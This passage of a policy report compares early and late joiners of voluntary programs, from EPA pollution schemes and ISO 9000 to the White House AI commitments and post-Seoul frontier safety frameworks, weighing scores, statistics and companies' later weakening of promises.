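The former members praised the free technical help, the standard method for counting emissions and the chance to learn from other companies. They also valued the EPA's name, which one called the "premier benefit" in some cases, and others said becoming greener had helped them win contracts. So recognition mattered to these companies, whatever their shareholders thought. Several also saw membership as preparation for future regulation, which would have given them a reason to learn to measure their emissions even if they were not yet ready to cut them.

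The interviews also revealed weaknesses. The program gave companies too much flexibility and time on their early goals, and it did not raise its standards enough as it grew. It also did too little to distinguish high-achieving members from the others. Only four full-time employees worked on it at any one time, which may help explain why.

The companies complained mainly about how the program ended. They learned of the decision to end it only about a month before the annual meeting, and some kept their plane tickets to complain to the EPA in person. One representative described the program as "an absolute success until it was terminated". Another had heard many people say they would never sign up for an EPA program again, because they had staked their own credibility on persuading their companies to join this one.

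## Whether late joiners did less in other voluntary programs

Researchers have measured the effects of only a small number of American voluntary programs, according to a review by EPA (2016), and few researchers compared members by when they joined. Such a comparison is possible for two more EPA programs, WasteWise and 33/50, and for ISO 9000, an international quality standard that is unrelated to pollution but has had many early and late adopters.

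### Who reported to WasteWise

WasteWise opened in 1994, and companies, public bodies and nonprofits could join for free. A new member registered and set its own goals for reducing waste. It was required to send the EPA a progress report every year, but it could advertise its membership even if it didn't send one.

In *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, Delmas and Keller (2005) studied which WasteWise members kept their promise to report. They expected latecomers to do worse, for a reason that applies even if latecomers are no different from other organizations. Early in a program, nobody knows whether the agency will enforce the rules, so a cautious member complies. Organizations that join later can see what happens to members that don't. WasteWise members that failed to report faced no consequences, and at the time of the study the EPA had not dropped any of them.

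Delmas and Keller sent a questionnaire to all 947 members in December 1999 and January 2000. They received 106 replies and could use 96 of them in their main regression, a probit model, which gives each organization a score and converts it into a probability using the normal curve. The table shows the coefficients for year of joining, which are changes in the score compared with joining in 1994. The last column applies each coefficient to an organization that would have had a 61 percent chance of reporting, the sample average, if it had joined in 1994.

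| Year joined | Coefficient (standard error) | Chance of reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | – | 61% |
| 1995 | −0.335 (0.703) | 48% |
| 1996 | 0.988 (0.813) | 90% |
| 1997 | 0.042 (0.567) | 63% |
| 1998 | −0.308 (0.538) | 49% |
| 1999 | −2.030 (0.883) | 4% |

Only the 1999 result is statistically significant, and even that estimate is very imprecise. The data are consistent with a reporting chance of anywhere from almost zero to 49 percent for the 1999 group and from about 14 to 85 percent for the 1998 group.

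The 1999 group is also the hardest to judge because its members had belonged for about a year at most when they received the questionnaire, so many may not have had a year's progress to report. If latecomers were learning that the rules were lax, reporting should have started to decline among organizations that joined in 1996, 1997 and 1998, when other members were already failing to report without penalty, but the estimates show no steady decline.

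Members that reported were far more likely to answer the questionnaire. The 64 respondents that said they reported made up over 40 percent of the roughly 150 members that reported in 1999, while only about 5 percent of the other members replied. This imbalance alone would not make latecomers look worse, but it could if early joiners that had stopped reporting were especially reluctant to answer. The answers seem to have been honest, since Delmas and Keller checked them against the EPA's records and found only one organization that wrongly claimed to report.

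Later entrants were more likely to say they joined because membership was free, and organizations that gave this reason reported less. But the regression adjusts for stated motives, so this difference can't explain the 1999 result unless organizations misdescribed why they joined.

Reporting is also a poor measure of whether a member reduced its waste. Members that already belonged to local or regional waste-reduction programs were less likely to report to WasteWise, though they may well have been doing more to reduce waste than other members. Delmas and Keller suggest that these organizations had learned from the other programs that nobody enforced the rules. The organizations may also have had enough paperwork already.

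### Toxic releases in the 33/50 program

Data on the 33/50 program are much better, because factories had to report their toxic releases to a public federal inventory whether or not they joined. The program ran from 1991 to 1995 and measured progress from 1988. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam 2008) reports that the EPA first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, which accounted for over three quarters of all releases. It invited another 4,534 companies in July 1991 and about 5,100 more by 1995. In all, 1,294 companies joined.

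The EPA gave companies a certificate of appreciation for joining and did not penalize those that later dropped out. Innes and Sam also found evidence that regulators inspected members less closely, although the agency had said joining would not affect enforcement. A company could therefore benefit from joining before it had cut any releases.

Economists disagree about whether the program reduced pollution at all. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that members in the chemical industry cut their releases more than non-members did. A later study of more industries argued that the effect disappeared after adjusting for general trends and for cuts made before the program began. Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturing firms, all invited in 1991, and found that joining did reduce pollution. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no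 effect when they compared facilities that had committed to the program with other facilities owned by the same member companies. (The Khanna who worked with Vidovic is not the one who worked with Damon.)

These comparisons are between participants and non-participants. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that earlier studies of the program had not separated firms by when they joined. Their study did, using data on 12,463 facilities, of which 860 took part. They counted facilities that joined in 1991 as early joiners and those that joined afterward as late joiners.

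In simplified form, their equation is:

Change in log releases = ρ × previous year's change + E × (early joiner) + L × (late joiner, after joining) + controls + error

Here E and L are the differences between each group's yearly change and that of comparable non-participants. Measuring changes avoids a weakness of the main Climate Challenge regression, which compared levels. Bi and Khanna also tried to correct for selection by using the EPA's early invitations and facilities' releases in 1988 and 1989 as excluded variables. The table gives their results, with standard errors in brackets.

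| Chemicals | Joined in 1991 | Joined after 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 | −0.882 (0.330) | 0.184 (0.144) |
| The 15 that do not damage the ozone layer | −0.770 (0.366) | 0.225 (0.162) |
| The two that do | −0.702 (0.373) | 0.051 (0.156) |

For all 17 chemicals together, early joiners cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants did, but late joiners did not. The last two rows matter because an international treaty was already phasing out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. Early joiners also cut their releases of the other 15 faster than non-participants did, so they were not simply taking credit for the phase-out.

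The pattern is the same as in the Climate Challenge, but the statistical evidence that the two groups differed is stronger. The coefficients for all 17 chemicals differ by 1.066. Bi and Khanna do not report the covariance of the two estimates, but the standard error of the difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors, which is 0.474. The difference is more than twice that sum, so it would be significant even if the standard error were that large. The Climate Challenge difference would not be significant under the same test.

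The size of the early joiners' effect is much harder to believe. Because releases are in logarithms, a coefficient of −0.882 means that if a comparable non-participant's releases stayed level for a year, an early joiner's would fall by about 59 percent. After five years, early joiners would release only about 1 percent as much as they otherwise would have. Innes and Sam report that participants' releases fell by 59.3 percent between 1990 and 1996, compared with 42.9 percent for non-participants. Participants' releases therefore ended about 29 percent lower than if they had fallen at the non-participants' rate. These totals combine early and late joiners, but if the early group had nearly eliminated its releases, the effect on the totals should have been obvious.

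The excluded variables may be part of the problem. The EPA first invited the companies with the largest releases, and a company that learns it is on that list might start cutting its releases whether or not it joins. Bi and Khanna's statistical tests did not reject their choice of variables, but such tests can miss a flaw that all the variables share.

The comparison by date also comes from a conference draft that Bi and Khanna marked as preliminary. The abstract of their later published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), reports that participants cut releases faster than non-participants and does not mention joining dates.

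#### Who the late joiners were

Early joiners of the Climate Challenge had spent more on pollution controls than late joiners. In 33/50, by contrast, Bi and Khanna describe the early joiners as large polluters under pressure to improve, and later joiners as more likely to be smaller polluters. So late joiners can do worse even when they don't start out as the heaviest polluters. Large polluters may have had more cheap ways to cut pollution, and they had more bad publicity to overcome after the government began publishing data on toxic releases in 1989.

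Bi and Khanna suggest that some late joiners wanted to share the reputation the program had already earned. They did not test this motive, and some companies joined late because the EPA had not invited them sooner. The EPA invited about 140 of the participating companies after 1991.

Randomly timed invitations could show whether a later start weakens commitment. The EPA's staggered invitations come close to this, but the agency invited companies in order of how much they polluted.

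### First and second adopters of ISO 9000

ISO 9000 is a standard for how companies should document and check their routines to keep quality consistent. Outside auditors certify companies that meet it. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a 2004 study as evidence that the standard's first adopters outperformed later ones.

Naveh, Marcus and Moon (2004), who ran that study, summarize it differently in *Implementing ISO 9000*. They surveyed 1,150 quality managers to test whether first movers gain more, and concluded that learning explained performance better than timing did. First movers did well by learning from their own experience, and second movers by learning from others'. Timing may still have made some difference, but the study does not support a general rule that latecomers perform worse. It therefore supports the two-stage theory of adoption less strongly than Delmas and Montes-Sancho imply.

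Ivanova, Minutolo and Marcus (2016), in *Direct and Vicarious Learning and Firm Performance*, appear to have used the same survey of American and Canadian companies, which had a response rate of 22.7 percent. They measured something close to decoupling by asking managers whether their company regularly ignored its quality system, found it an unnecessary burden, used it as part of the normal routine, and left preparations for outside audits to the last minute.

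Companies that built the standard into their existing processes used it more fully (standardized coefficient 0.275). Learning from customers and suppliers had a much smaller effect (0.057), and relying on consultants had no detectable effect. These figures suggest that a company's work on its own processes matters more than what a latecomer can learn from customers and suppliers that already use the standard.

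Ivanova and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Gray, Anand and Roth that did find an advantage for early adopters. The study compared how well certified plants and similar uncertified ones complied with required processes. Certified plants did better, and the gap was larger for early adopters than for late ones. The two results could both be right, since complying with procedures is different from performing well.

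ISO 9000 is an imperfect guide to climate programs because a company that uses it well keeps most of the benefit through fewer defects and lower costs, while cutting carbon dioxide mostly benefits other people. A latecomer to ISO 9000 may also have customers who notice bad products, but a utility's customers can't tell from their electricity how much carbon dioxide it emitted. Good performance by late ISO 9000 adopters therefore doesn't show that late joiners of a climate program would cut emissions. The survey also relied on quality managers to judge systems they ran themselves.

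### Whether symbolic members start to act

Joining for show might lead a company to act later. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue this about what they call aspirational talk, in which a company publicly promises more than it currently does. Outsiders can then hold the company to its promises. Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn make a related argument for open membership, which admits firms that sign symbolically and may later be drawn into real change.

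Suppose that 40 of a program's 100 members make real cuts, and that stricter entry rules would have admitted only those 40. If outside pressure gets ten of the other 60 to act, but four of the 40 give up because membership has lost its value, open entry has given the program a net gain of six active members. If instead four start acting and ten give up, the result is a net loss of six. Delmas and Keller also see a case for accepting some free riding in return for wider membership, if the program has graded levels.

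Some evidence from WasteWise suggests that outside pressure led members to keep their promises only where the people applying it could see whether they had. Organizations that had joined to improve relations with the EPA and to learn about reducing waste were more likely to report (a coefficient of 0.495, with a standard error of 0.198). Those that had joined to impress their employees and communities were not (0.062, with a standard error of 0.183). The EPA knew who had reported, while local residents had no easy way to find out.

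Reporting was also more likely where the chief executive or president supported the program (0.424, standard error 0.164). Delmas and Keller suggest that leaders who commit to a program stake their own credibility on it, which fits the argument about aspirational talk. But leaders who care about waste may both support the program and make sure the reports are submitted.

In the 33/50 program, anyone could look up a factory's toxic releases, yet late joiners had made no detectable extra cuts by 1995. This is some evidence against the idea that joining leads companies to act, though the latest joiners had little time to change. According to Innes and Sam, however, participants' names took effort to obtain, even for a researcher, so a campaigner who found a factory with high releases might not have known that its owner had promised to cut them.

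Companies might also act without outside pressure. A company that joined 33/50 had to file a plan for reducing its releases, and more than 82 percent of participants set specific targets. Innes and Sam suggest that this planning could itself lead to cuts, for example by prompting a company to audit its pollution.

If new members usually participate only symbolically at first and become more active with time, the newest members of any program will look the worst, as they did in WasteWise. We can't tell from a single survey whether the 1999 joiners were less committed or just newer. Even a few years of data may not be enough, given the delayed improvement that Heo and colleagues found among Climate Challenge members.

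| Program | Late joiners | Outcome measured | Early–late difference | Strength of design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WasteWise | Joined in 1999 | Whether members filed annual reports | 1999 joiners reported less than 1994 joiners; no clear differences for 1995–98 | Weak: 11% response rate, and the late group had belonged for about a year at most |
| 33/50 | Joined after 1991 | Yearly change in toxic releases | Early joiners cut releases faster than non-participants; late joiners did not | Moderate: required reporting and many facilities, but doubtful excluded variables and a preliminary draft |
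| ISO 9000, managers' survey | "Second movers" | Performance, as reported by quality managers | Learning mattered more than timing; both groups could do well | Weak for this question: managers judged their own systems |
| ISO 9000, matched plants | Later adopters | Compliance with required processes | Larger advantage over uncertified plants for early adopters | Moderate: similar plants for comparison, but compliance is not performance |

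## Whether later signers of the White House AI commitments did less

In 2023 the White House ran a voluntary program in which AI companies promised to take safety measures that the law did not require. They faced no penalty for falling short. Companies signed in three rounds, and researchers later scored every signer on the same 30 questions. Second-round signers scored far lower than first-round signers, but the date of signing is only one of several possible reasons.

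### What the companies promised

According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago*, seven companies signed on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more signers that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

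All of them made essentially the same eight commitments:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, with both their own staff and outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them
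- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens understand it

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a way to check what they did.

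The July and September signers agreed to slightly different terms. The July text covered models more powerful than any released by then, and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the models a new one had to surpass. The September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have kept improving its models for years without any of them being covered, whereas the September wording would cover its next improved model. The change made the commitments more relevant to the new signers, most of which were not competing to build the most powerful models.

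### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. A company met an indicator if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

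The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, or on its main AI product if it generally did not build models. The scores use evidence gathered by December 31, 2024. The conference version of the paper came out in October 2025 with the same scores.

Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a difference of two or three indicators between two companies means little.

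The table shows the scores that the paper lists for each company and the averages that it reports for each round.

| Signed | Companies and scores (%) | Reported average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Cohere 43.3, Adobe 36.7, Palantir 36.7, Scale AI 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 | 44.6 |
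| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 | – |

The reported average for September is 44.6 percent, but the listed scores average 42.9. The difference comes from Palantir and Scale AI, which are listed at 36.7 percent each but appear in a chart in the paper at 47 and 40 percent. Using the chart's figures gives the reported average. Wang and colleagues printed the same list and average in the conference version.

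The company-by-company tables suggest a reason for the discrepancy. Palantir automatically got three points for protecting model weights because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones). Its score is 46.7 percent with those points and 36.7 percent without them. Scale AI's table shows 11 indicators met, or 36.7 percent, so the 40 percent in the chart is probably an error. The tables give a September average of 44.2 percent, the figure used in the calculations below.

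None of these corrections changes the overall result. July signers met about 21 of the 30 indicators on average, and September signers met about 13. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 6,435 ways to divide these 15 companies into groups of seven and eight, and only 13 of them would give the group of seven as large a lead as the July signers had. But this comparison can't show whether signing early had anything to do with the gap.

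### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten signers.

All six Forum members signed in July. Inflection was the only other July signer, so it is the only company that can help separate early signing from Forum membership. It scored 36.7 percent, below the September average, which counts against the idea that early signing goes with better performance, but one company is very weak evidence. Because no Forum member signed later, there is no way to check whether a member that signed late would have scored well.

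Forum membership raised scores because members automatically met two indicators, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a group that shares information on risks. Without these indicators, the gap narrows only slightly, with July signers scoring 68 percent and September signers 46 percent.

Forum membership may also have helped companies in ways that are harder to remove from the scores. The Forum publishes technical reports, partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge also tended to belong to their trade association, and it is similarly unclear whether the association helped its members or attracted companies that were already more involved. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after signing the commitments, so membership can't explain why they signed early.

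### Whether the commitments suited the later signers

The September signers included companies with very different businesses. Palantir sells data analysis software, and Scale AI sells its own products and tests other developers' models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments made little sense for companies like these, and recommend that future programs tailor commitments to what each company does.

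Scale AI shows how a poor fit can lower a score. It had red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 but got no credit for this because the researchers were scoring Donovan, Scale AI's own product for military and intelligence work. The company also got no default points for protecting model weights, though Palantir did.

But leaving out Palantir and Scale AI raises the September average only to 45 percent. The poor fit sometimes helped later signers too. Companies whose flagship models did not produce sound or images automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content, which benefited six of the eight September signers but only two of the seven July signers.

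The table breaks down the scores by commitment. The percentages were calculated from the company-by-company tables, and the last row combines three commitments.

| Commitment (number of indicators) | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming (3) | 57% | 21% |
| Information sharing (4) | 75% | 34% |
| Protecting model weights (3) | 38% | 13% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws (2) | 71% | 6% |
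| Marking AI-generated content (4) | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting, research on risks and wider benefits (14) | 67% | 49% |

The September signers' 13 percent for protecting model weights comes entirely from Palantir's default points. Without the two commitments that have default points (protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content), the overall gap is wider, with July signers scoring 68 percent and September signers 39 percent.

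So indicators that didn't apply to some companies can't explain most of the difference. However, a company with a less capable model has less reason to spend heavily on some safety measures. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon matters more for the most capable models, and most of these came from July signers. The September signers' low scores for red-teaming could therefore partly reflect the lower risk of their models.

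This excuse is weaker for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a company doesn't need a leading model to offer rewards. Adobe, which extended its existing reward program to its image generator, Firefly, was the only September signer to earn a point for this commitment. This is some of the better evidence that later signers did less, or at least disclosed less.

### Whether earlier signers just had more time

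The July signers had about seven more weeks than the September signers to act and publish their documents. Wang and colleagues accept that the extra time may have helped, but note that both groups had over 15 months before the scoring. They suggest that the July signers' business practices fitted the commitments better.

Their reply is convincing for the September signers. The earlier signers had seven more weeks, only about a tenth more time, which is unlikely to explain why they met seven more of the 30 indicators. The reply is not convincing for Apple, which had about five months. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so. By comparison, the EPA gave Climate Leaders members two years just to set a goal. Apple's score of 13.3 percent is therefore weak evidence about whether companies that sign late are less committed.

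Seven weeks is also a short delay compared with those in the Climate Challenge, where late utilities joined nine months to more than three years late. A September signer had little time to see whether the government would enforce the commitments or whether the July signers were keeping them, so Delmas and Keller's idea that latecomers learn from lax enforcement probably explains little here.

Companies that signed in September were also not necessarily reluctant. If the White House approached the leading AI developers first, the signing dates reflect the government's priorities more than the companies' enthusiasm. Joining dates in the EPA's 33/50 program are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the EPA invited the largest polluters first.

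### What a company publishes and what it does

A low score could mean that a company did little or that it published little about what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies may have good reasons to keep some measures private, especially details of how they protect their model weights.

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but got no points for red-teaming. Its documents did not show that the internal exercises covered the required risks, and they gave too little detail about the external ones. The score therefore does not measure how thoroughly Salesforce tested its models.

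Small differences in what companies disclosed could also affect their scores for rewarding people who report flaws. Inflection earned a point for a closed pilot program that invited security researchers to look for weaknesses. Cohere also had an invitation-only program but got no point because it published too little about the program to evaluate.

High scores may also be misleading. OpenAI received both points for its reward program. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, had criticized the program for excluding problems with OpenAI's models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported his criticism a year after the first signing. OpenAI may have changed the program before the scoring ended, but Wang and colleagues based both points on its 2023 announcement.

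Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the reward programs of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A yes-or-no indicator doesn't measure such weakness. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, an advocacy group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through, but he was talking about AI companies in general, not late signers.

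The public reporting commitment offers the fairest comparison of July and September signers, because it was a promise to publish information. July signers met 76 percent of its indicators and September signers met roughly 60 percent. This gap was smaller than the one for the commitments overall, which suggests that differences in what companies chose to disclose may account for part of the overall gap.

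The AI scores and the emission cuts that utilities reported share a weakness: both rely on what companies wrote about themselves. But Wang and colleagues asked every company the same questions, so a company could not choose which commitments counted.

### No scores from before signing, and none for companies that didn't sign

Even a perfect measure of what companies did by the end of 2024 would not show how signing changed their behavior. According to the Benton Institute's summary, MIT Technology Review checked on the July signers after a year and found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but it was unclear whether the companies would have done these things anyway.

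Companies clearly earned some of the points for work they began before signing. Meta met two indicators through a climate partnership and an educational program that it had described in 2022. Salesforce met the indicator on protecting children by taking part in a task force, for which the researchers cited a 2019 document. Companies with a long record of such work would have scored well even without signing.

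Suppose an early signer met 18 of the 30 indicators before signing and 21 at the end of 2024, while a later signer went from 8 to 13. The early signer would score higher, 70 percent against 43, but the later signer would have improved more. The published scores are equally consistent with this case and with one in which later signers did nothing.

The scores also can't show whether any company's participation was symbolic, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed. The Climate Challenge study is stronger on this point because it included utilities that never joined, used measured emissions and tried to correct for selection. But neither study measured performance before the early joiners signed.

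The AI study is much easier to check, however, because it explains each of its 480 decisions and cites the documents behind them. Those explanations show that Palantir received points by default. Researchers could use the same indicators to score what companies had published by June 2023, before anyone signed, and what developers outside the program, such as xAI and Mistral, have published. This would show how much each group improved and whether companies that never signed improved just as much.

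## Whether followers in later AI safety pledges resemble late joiners

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a more specific promise at a government summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Three already had one, so the frameworks allow another comparison between first movers and followers.

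### How the frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to the report's 2024 edition.

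At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish the thresholds before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Four more companies had signed by February 7, 2025, when the UK government updated the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

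The French summit took place in February 2025. A March 2025 copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes ten finished frameworks and a draft from xAI. xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework in August, and NVIDIA had published its own by December, bringing the number of finished frameworks to twelve.

More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). At least five companies must therefore have published finished frameworks between January and March 2025, close to the deadline. This timing is fairly good evidence that the Seoul promise led some followers to publish documents they would otherwise have published later or not at all.

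The December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. If those two are counted, eight of the 20 signers had not kept the central promise ten months after the deadline.

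These eight are the clearest candidates for symbolic participation among the AI companies, because they promised a document and did not produce it. Some may have thought their models were too weak to need one, but that would have been a reason not to sign.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments. Of the other 17 signers, nine had published one by the end of 2025. Comparing the two records would be misleading, because the three early adopters had already done most of what the commitments required when they signed. Inflection is hard to fit into any theory about timing, because it was also in the first group to sign the White House commitments in 2023.

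### Whether earlier adopters have better frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. It graded each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

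The table also shows a simpler measure: how many of nine common elements METR found in each framework. The elements include capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a schedule for testing. Neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues compared companies by date, so the element counts and the averages that follow are this report's calculations from their figures.

| Company | First framework | Finished by March 2025 | Common elements (of 9) | SaferAI score |
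| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | Yes | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | Yes | 9 | 20% |
| G42 | After Seoul | Yes | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | After Seoul | Yes | 9 | 21% |
| Microsoft | After Seoul | Yes | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | After Seoul | Yes | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | After Seoul | Yes | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | After Seoul | Yes | 5 | 10% |
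| Cohere | After Seoul | Yes | 4 | 8% |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft only | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Later in 2025 | No | 5 | 16% |

The March list came out about a month after the deadline, so a company that was a week or two late would still have a "yes" in the third column.

The three early adopters scored 29 percent on average, and the nine followers about 16 percent. Of the 220 possible groups of three from these twelve companies, only three average as high as the early adopters, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But it depends on two of the early adopters. The third, Google DeepMind, scored below the followers Meta and G42, an Emirati technology group whose framework SaferAI helped to write.

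xAI and NVIDIA, the two companies without a finished framework in March 2025, each scored 16 percent, about the same as the average for the seven followers that had one. Scores therefore do not keep falling with later dates.

Other raters would put the early adopters further ahead. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The count of common elements also favors the early adopters, but METR drew up its original list from what the three early frameworks had in common, so those companies were almost certain to have all nine.

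The early adopters have also had more time to revise their frameworks. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, while most followers were still on their first version. A fairer test would compare each company's first version, or frameworks of the same age.

Differences in what the companies build may explain some of the gap, as with the White House scores. Cohere, for example, left out the risk of AI systems replicating themselves because it considered research on such risks immature. Companies that lead in AI capabilities face more questions about these risks. Two of the three early adopters are also the two highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, so the two AI comparisons share many companies and are not independent evidence.

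Followers made the strongest promises on some points. G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk, and it promised yearly outside audits of its compliance with the framework. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders in AI capability scored best.

Their two explanations are that the leading developers may have something to learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises may be easier to publish when nobody expects the company to carry them out soon. If the second is right, a follower could have an excellent framework and still be participating symbolically.

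#### Promises and practice

The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a company that wrote a detailed document and ignored it would still score well. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without publishing the usual document describing them. Its draft framework had also set capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability in July 2025. The final framework, published the next month, left those thresholds out.

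This is a clear example of decoupling by a follower. But researchers have not checked all twelve companies' conduct against their own frameworks in the same way, so it is unclear whether followers break their promises more often than early adopters.

### Early adopters that weakened their promises

Early adopters have also gone back on promises. METR's December 2025 list shows revisions to only four frameworks, those of the three early adopters and xAI. All four companies have since dropped or loosened at least one commitment in a revision.

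| Company | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A dedicated effort to find new categories of risk | No comparable commitment |
| Google DeepMind | Safety arguments "will be updated" through testing | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| xAI | Outside experts to test its safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| Anthropic | A pause without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do | Promise removed |

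Google DeepMind also made a threshold vaguer. Version 2.0 of its framework described a dangerous ability to speed up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example. Version 3.0 refers to a substantial acceleration without a figure. Without a number, a company can more easily argue that its model has not crossed the threshold.

Only four companies had revised their frameworks, and most followers had not yet had occasion to backtrack, so these cases do not show that early adopters are more likely to do so. The revisions also contained improvements, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers a wider range of risks than any other company's. A company might also tighten its internal rules while publishing fewer details.

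#### Anthropic and the promise to pause

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed it to pause development on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That appears to conflict with the promise at Seoul, which made no exception for competition.

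The argument for such an exception is a version of the free-rider problem. Only the company that pauses loses sales and falls behind its competitors, while everyone shares any gain in safety. If an equally capable competitor carries on, it will build the dangerous model anyway, and the more cautious company may have less influence over how people use it.

The argument against it is that competitors can all use the same excuse. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither pauses, even if both would prefer that both stop. The promise then fails when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that if developers measure risk against competitors, standards could fall across the industry.

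They treat Anthropic's revision more favorably than the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic published a long explanation of why it thought the change was appropriate. An explanation helps outsiders judge whether a company has learned something or is making things easier for itself. But it does not replace the promise that was removed, and Anthropic's 34 percent score is for the version that still included that promise.

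Withdrawing a promise is also different from symbolic participation. A company can end decoupling, the gap between its policy and its practice, by improving the practice or weakening the policy. A company that openly drops a promise it does not intend to keep may look worse than one that leaves the promise in place and ignores it, even though only the first is candid.

The case also points to a difference between cutting emissions and promising to pause. A utility that has paid for a cleaner power plant has little reason to go back to a dirtier one. An AI company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while its models are far from dangerous, but keeping that promise means giving up revenue once the models are both risky and profitable. Early adoption may therefore be a poorer guide to later conduct for AI companies than it was for utilities.

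### The pledges of September 2026

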